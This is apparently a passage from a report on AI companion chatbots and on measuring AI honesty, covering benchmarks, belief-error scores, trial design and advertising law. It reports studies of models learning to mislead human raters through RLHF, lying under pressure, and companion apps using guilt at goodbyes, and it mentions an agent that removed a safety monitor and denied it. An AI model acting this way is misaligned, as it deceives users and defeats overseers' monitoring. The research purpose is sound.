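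Researchers would measure beliefs before the trial and in weeks 1, 4, 8 and 12, asking separately about the companion's identity, its feelings, what experts think and who can read the messages. The other main outcomes would be distress and dependence. Fang and colleagues' trial tracked loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use every week, and the same measures would work here. The researchers should also keep the companion's replies, because a reply that begs the user to stay could undo a reminder's effect within a minute. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used manipulative tactics, such as guilt, when users said goodbye.

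**Dropout** could reverse the result. Suppose that 20% of users without reminders become distressed and 26% of users with them do. If half of the distressed users in the reminder group delete the app and stop answering surveys, while everyone else stays, 87 of every 100 people in that group will remain, and 13 of those 87, or 15%, will be distressed. The reminder will then seem to reduce distress when it actually increases it. The trial therefore has to keep surveying people who leave the app. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, did this, and 108 of the 439 people in its second survey no longer used chatbots. But 1,182 people had taken the first survey about a year earlier, so the study had lost 63% of them.

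If a survey beforehand explains 45% of the variation in later answers, about 384 people per group would be enough to detect a change in distress of 0.15 standard deviations. If 60% of participants stay for twelve weeks, the researchers need to recruit 640 per group, or 3,200 in all.

The researchers should define vulnerable users before the trial starts, for instance as people with high loneliness or depression scores, and separately as people who begin with a strong belief that the companion is conscious. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would expect reminders to hurt isolated users most, while supporters of reminders would expect the firm believers to gain most. If half of the participants count as isolated, a trial with 384 people per group could detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between their response to reminders and everyone else's, but not a much smaller one. People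 with current psychosis would need a separate study under clinical supervision. Excluding them altogether would leave one of the main arguments for reminders untested.

An independent board should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the study for any group. Checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, so the researchers need to fix the number of checks and the thresholds for stopping in advance. Requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit would be sensible. If a participant in any group reports suicidal thoughts, the software should pause the reminders and a trained person should make contact. The analysis should still count that participant in the original group, because otherwise the comparison would leave out the people the reminders harmed most.

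Even this trial would be too small to settle the claim about suicide. If none of the 640 people in a group came to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 210 (by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of people). Replika alone reportedly had more than 30 million users by August 2024, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 3,000 cases among that many people. Only the companies have enough users to detect a risk that small. They could do so by introducing any new reminder to a randomly chosen group of users first and giving outside researchers the records of serious incidents among users with and without it.

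## Judging an AI's honesty by what its users come to believe

Suppose a companion chatbot keeps no memories between sessions, and opens each one with "I don't keep memories between our chats, darling" and a winking emoji. The sentence is true, but a user who thinks the wink means the chatbot is teasing will still assume that it remembers her nut allergy, and may get a recipe with almonds.

Whether the chatbot has been honest depends on what honesty requires. Accuracy requires the statement to be true. Sincerity requires the speaker to state what it believes, which for a chatbot usually means what it answers when nothing in the situation pushes it to answer otherwise. Outcome-level honesty requires the listener to end up with a truer picture. Small changes to the example separate the three:

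| What happens | Accurate | Sincere | User's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot plainly denies having a memory, and the user believes it | Yes | Yes | Truer |
| It adds "darling" and the wink, and she takes the denial as a joke | Yes | Yes | No truer |
| It denies having a memory after an update has given it one, which its instructions don't mention | No | Yes | Less true |
| On the operator's orders it boasts of a perfect memory, and she tests it and finds out | No | No | Truer |
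| Its instructions wrongly state that it has a memory and order it to deny this, so its denial is true by accident | Yes | No | Truer |

The wink can mislead the user even though the statement is accurate and sincere. The boast leaves her better informed, but the operator isn't honest just because its lie failed. A good disclosure has to be accurate, be sincere and leave the user better informed, and researchers need a different test for each standard.

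### Testing whether models state what they believe

Many tests presented as honesty tests measure accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that a model can look more honest on such tests simply by knowing more facts. Their benchmark tests sincerity. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and includes a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. They also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied. They score accuracy separately by comparing the neutral answers with the truth.

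Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. In a table of ten well-known ones, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The percentages are for models from early 2025 or before, which newer ones have replaced. Small differences between models mean little, because the automated scoring agreed with hand labels on only 86.4% of the 150 examples checked.

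Later researchers have used the benchmark to test ways of making models more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which tries adjusting models' internal activity, lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In the kind closest to a self-disclosure, the system prompt gives the model facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. For example, a shopping assistant might be told to favour the retailer's own brands and deny doing so.

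The chatbot with the wink would pass this kind of test. Ren and colleagues deliberately counted only false statements, not deception by withholding the truth. They counted evasive answers separately from lies and defined their honesty score as 1 minus the lie rate, so a chatbot that dodged every question about its memory would score 100%. They also defined a model's belief as its answer in neutral conditions, so a model trained to make the same false claim about itself in every context would pass too.

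### Scoring the listener's beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, score the listener instead. They had language models hold conversations in which one tried to persuade the other, for example to come and view a house. The seller knew the true features of the house. Another model then reported what the buyer believed about each feature, and the researchers calculated

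belief misalignment = (listener's total error after − total error before) / number of the speaker's messages

For example, before talking to a companion chatbot, a user gives a 60% probability to the false proposition that it will remember her next week, and 80% to the true one that the company can keep a copy of what she types. Her errors are 0.6 and 0.2, or 0.8 in total. After five affectionate messages she gives 80% and 60%, so her errors are 0.8 and 0.4, or 1.2 in total. The total has risen by 0.4 over five messages, so the score is 0.4/5, or 0.08.

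The formula divides by the number of messages, so a chatbot that does the same damage over ten messages scores half as badly as one that does it over five. Researchers comparing disclosures should therefore report the total as well. The formula also subtracts the error the listener started with, so a chatbot that leaves a mistaken user as mistaken as before scores zero. Philosophers disagree about whether that is deception. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Chisholm and Feehan to support the view that a speaker can deceive by letting someone continue in a false belief. A disclosure meant to correct the belief has failed if it scores zero, so researchers need to look at the remaining error as well as the change.

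To see whether the score matches what people mean by deception, the researchers had 20 annotators rate 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness.

| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How far the listener moved away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Messages a model judged deceptive | 0.672 |
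| Falsehood count | Messages containing false information | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A model's rating of each message from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment ranked first, but its lead over the runner-up could easily be chance, because with 60 conversations the 95% interval around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87. The annotators were also, in effect, rating other people's conversations. Their agreement supports the score as a measure of how deceptive a conversation looks, but gives little information about whether human buyers would have formed the beliefs the model reported.

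The effect of ordinary training to follow instructions depended on the task. In the house conversations, the trained versions misled the buyer more than the raw versions of the same models did (0.67 against 0.20 for the larger Llama model, and 0.49 against 0.37 for the smaller one). When the smaller model played a nutritionist, the same kind of training reduced misalignment from 0.44 to 0.13. A test of honesty in one setting therefore poorly predicts honesty in another, and a companion app needs tests that involve companionship.

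Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small Llama model with a penalty for misleading the buyer. It scored 0.11 in the house task, against 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, which they report as a 77.6% reduction. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the published scores have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while the formula itself gives negative values when a listener's beliefs improve. They describe the loss in performance as insignificant, but the average score for persuading the buyer fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40.

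### When people are the listeners

The clearest evidence that an AI can become more misleading without anyone intending it comes from an older experiment with human evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The researchers had a small model answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, before and after this training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

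After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. To measure how misleading the model had become, the researchers looked only at questions it got wrong both before and after training. People accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. When the reward was instead based on the public's preferences between chatbots, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming task with ten computer science students, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to write programs that passed the simple checks people tend to run.

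Three minutes is very little time to check a passage of several thousand words, so the results describe people in a hurry, as most chatbot users probably are.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On the models in this experiment it did no better than chance, even though counting people's errors had revealed a problem. The detector may have been poor, or there may have been no internal sign of deceit, because a model can learn which arguments win approval without representing them as false.

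### What developers commit to

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. It reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty and transparency value requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, which covers accuracy and sincerity. A separate value, human agency, is closer to an outcome for users because it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

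OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier the company had reported that an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec included an example in which a true answer breaks the rules. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI (2025) marked the bare reply "about 150 million kilometers" as a violation because it "misleads the user by not mentioning the conflict". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

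Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should never try to create a false impression, whether through false statements, technically true ones or selective emphasis. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a commentary on the document's metaphors, quotes a more general line, that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it interacts with. The commentary objects that lying and deceiving imply an intention and a knowledge of the truth that a language model may not have.

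The word "try" makes Anthropic's rule depend on intent. If a developer instructed the companion to wink so that users would doubt the denial, the wink would plainly break the rule. But if the companion had learned to wink because users rated winking replies highly, as Wen and colleagues' model learned to make bad arguments, nobody would have tried to mislead the user, and she would be just as wrong about her allergy. The constitution also makes an exception for "performative assertions". Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples. The exception is reasonable when both sides know that the assertion is a performance, and a researcher can measure whether a companion's users know this.

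Measurement also changes what an operator can claim about its intentions. Before anyone has tested whether a wink tells users that the AI's claimed memory is invented, the operator can reasonably call their misunderstanding an accident. If it keeps relying on the wink after seeing that most users still believe the memory is real, it is knowingly leaving them with a false belief.

### The legal precedent: net impression

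For decades, US law has judged advertisements by their effect on consumers. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and concerns something that matters to their choices. The Commission considers the net impression of the whole advertisement, so it can find an advertisement deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

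In the 1980s Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk, and emphasised calcium. The claim about milk was true, but processing removes about 30% of the calcium. Kraft later added small type saying that a slice had 70% of the calcium of five ounces of milk. The Commission still found that the advertisements misled people about the calcium, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 1992. The small type is like the true disclaimer in the companion's greeting, and the emphasis on calcium is like the wink.

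When an advertisement's implied claim isn't obvious, the parties often argue over surveys. In a well-designed survey, researchers show the real advertisement to one random group and a version without the disputed element to a control group. They ask both groups what the advertisement communicated, starting with open questions, and subtract the control group's percentage from the other group's. Suppose 46% of people who see the companion's greeting conclude that the companion remembers past chats, and 30% of people who see the greeting without the wink conclude the same. The wink then accounts for 16 percentage points, and the other 30 come from people who already held the belief or got it elsewhere.

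An advertisement can break the law even if it misleads only a minority of buyers. In 1973 an appeals court upheld a finding against the tyre maker Firestone where a survey suggested that its advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of buyers. But the law holds a company responsible only for reasonable interpretations of its advertisement. If the company aims the advertisement at a particular group, such as children, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it.

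This standard suits chatbots better than the notice rules in California and New York because it would cover the advertising, the banner and the conversation together. But although it penalises companies for misleading people, it doesn't generally require them to correct mistaken beliefs they didn't help create. Also, a chatbot writes a different conversation for each user, whereas an advertisement is the same for everyone, so a survey would have to take a random sample of real conversations, with the users' permission, and test the impression each one leaves.

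### Objections

Listeners can misunderstand even an excellent explanation, and it seems unfair to call the speaker dishonest for that. Researchers can use a control group to exclude the mistakes people would have made anyway, then ask how many of the remaining mistakes a better disclosure would have prevented. In Lacko and Pappalardo's mortgage experiment, a redesigned form prevented about half of borrowers' wrong answers, and lenders could fairly be blamed for those. The mistakes that borrowers still made with the better form are weak evidence against anyone's honesty.

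Manipulation is a more serious worry. A chatbot rewarded when its users hold true beliefs could learn to produce those beliefs by any method that works. Suppose the company can keep a copy of a user's messages, but she thinks the chance of this is only 40%. The chatbot could falsely tell her that an employee is reading her messages as she types. If her estimate then rises to 95%, her error falls from 60 points to 5, and the chatbot gets an excellent outcome score for a lie. Frightening or nagging her might also work.

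This is a good reason to require accuracy and sincerity regardless of any outcome score. Anthropic similarly treats the constitution's few absolute prohibitions as limits on what Claude itself does, not as goals for Claude to promote. A developer could likewise forbid a model from misleading people without giving it the goal of making their beliefs true. Mowshowitz quotes a related concern from the new Model Spec, that a model may undermine someone's agency by privately deciding what they "really" want.

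Researchers are also safer using the outcome score to choose between a few disclosures that people have written and checked than rewarding a model for the effect of each conversation. They can then test the method of persuasion as well as the result. Anthropic regards it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out. After a study, researchers can tell participants how the message was meant to work and ask whether they object. Many people would object to the invented employee, though few would mind a plain sentence about memory.

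Some questions about AI are unsettled, especially whether a system has any experiences, so an outcome score has no known answer to compare users' beliefs with. Earlier sections described substitutes, such as asking users what experts think. Researchers can also test an AI's sincerity without knowing the answer. They could ask a chatbot about its feelings in neutral terms, then ask again under the instructions of a companion app whose users pay for affection. If the chatbot professes uncertainty in the first case and love in the second, at least one of the answers is insincere. The exception for performances would apply only if users understood that the companion was playing a part.

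A disclosure can help one audience and harm another. If it reduces the error of 80% of users by 10 points and increases the error of the other 20% by 25, average error falls by 3 points (8 − 5). Whether that is acceptable depends on who the 20% are and how much their mistake harms them, which isn't a statistical question. Researchers can at least name the groups that matter before the study and report results for each one. A chatbot could adapt its explanation to each user, but learning what persuades a particular person would also make it better able to manipulate that person.

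**Goodhart's law** is the principle that a measure loses its value once people use it as a target. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why human approval became a worse guide to correctness when the model was trained to obtain it. Belief error is harder to exploit than approval because it compares users' beliefs with an independent truth. But a company that knew the questions could write a notice that taught users the answers and nothing else. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of their 1,500 examples private to detect this kind of overfitting. A regulator could likewise keep some transfer questions private and replace the public ones each year.

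Finally, companies will be tempted to replace users with simulations, which cost almost nothing. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a naive listener, who assumes that whatever the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If the listener first gives a proposition the probability p, hearing the speaker affirm it raises this to

p(1 − ε) / (p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that her companion has no memory. If she thinks its statements are wrong 5% of the time, its denial that it has one raises her estimate to 83%. If she suspects that it is teasing and sets the error rate, ε, at 40%, the same denial raises her estimate to only 27%. A naive simulated user would therefore pass a disclosure that a real user doesn't believe. This risk is greatest with long-term users, who have the most reasons of their own for interpreting what a companion writes.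 AI judges also matched people poorly in Hong and Roth's prediction test. Simulated users are good enough for discarding bad drafts, but a company's published result should come from people.

### A form for reporting results

A company or researcher could report a disclosure test on one page. The form below is for the companion with the wink, and all its figures are invented. The researchers recruited 1,000 existing users and randomly gave half the disclosure for two weeks, while the other half saw a greeting of the same length that did not mention memory. They registered every pass mark before collecting data.

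The pass mark for belief error needs the most thought, because an arbitrary one is likely to be disputed later. Here the researchers first had a staff member explain the chatbot's memory to a few dozen users in person and answer their questions. This lowered the average error by 20 points, and they required the disclosure to lower it by half as much, or 10 points.

| Entry | Pass mark fixed in advance | Result | Verdict |
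|---|---|---|---|
| Target belief: the chatbot can't use what I told it last week | True in all of 100 test conversations | True in 100 | Pass |
| Baseline, from a separate pilot | Average error of at least 30 points, to leave room for improvement | 64 points | Pass |
| Recall, corrected for false recall | At least 80% | 90% (91% said they had seen it, as did 12% of the comparison group) | Pass |
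| Comprehension: explaining what the sentence means | At least 75% adequate | 81% | Pass |
| Belief error | At least 10 points lower than in the comparison group | 4 points lower, 57 against 61 (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7) | Fail |
| Behaviour: repeating a food to avoid when asking for a recipe a week later | At least 10 percentage points more users | 3 points more, 34% against 31% (95% interval −3 to 9) | Fail |
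| Harm: distress | 90% interval entirely below a rise of 0.15 standard deviations | Rise of 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | Pass |
| Harm: error about whether the company can keep messages | 90% interval entirely below a rise of 5 points | Rise of 1 point (−2 to 4) | Pass |
| Subgroups: daily users and everyone else | Belief error at least 5 points lower in each | Daily users 2 points higher, others 10 points lower | Fail |

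The disclosure has to pass in every row, so good recall can't make up for an unchanged belief. A company that had measured only recall and comprehension would have announced a success. A company that had also measured belief could have called that effect statistically significant, since the interval excludes zero, but the interval also excludes the 10-point change that the researchers had decided was worth having.

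The form also shows where the disclosure failed. Users remembered it and could explain what it meant, so larger type or simpler words are unlikely to help. But they didn't believe it, and the daily users, who made up half of each group, believed it least. They differed from everyone else by 12 points (95% interval roughly 5 to 19), which probably isn't chance. Daily users may be so used to the companion's teasing that they discount anything it adds a wink to.

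The next version should drop the endearment and the wink but keep the rest of the sentence unchanged. Comparing the two versions in new participants would show whether the tone was the problem. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 30 points, as in this example, detecting a 6-point improvement would take about 400 people per group.
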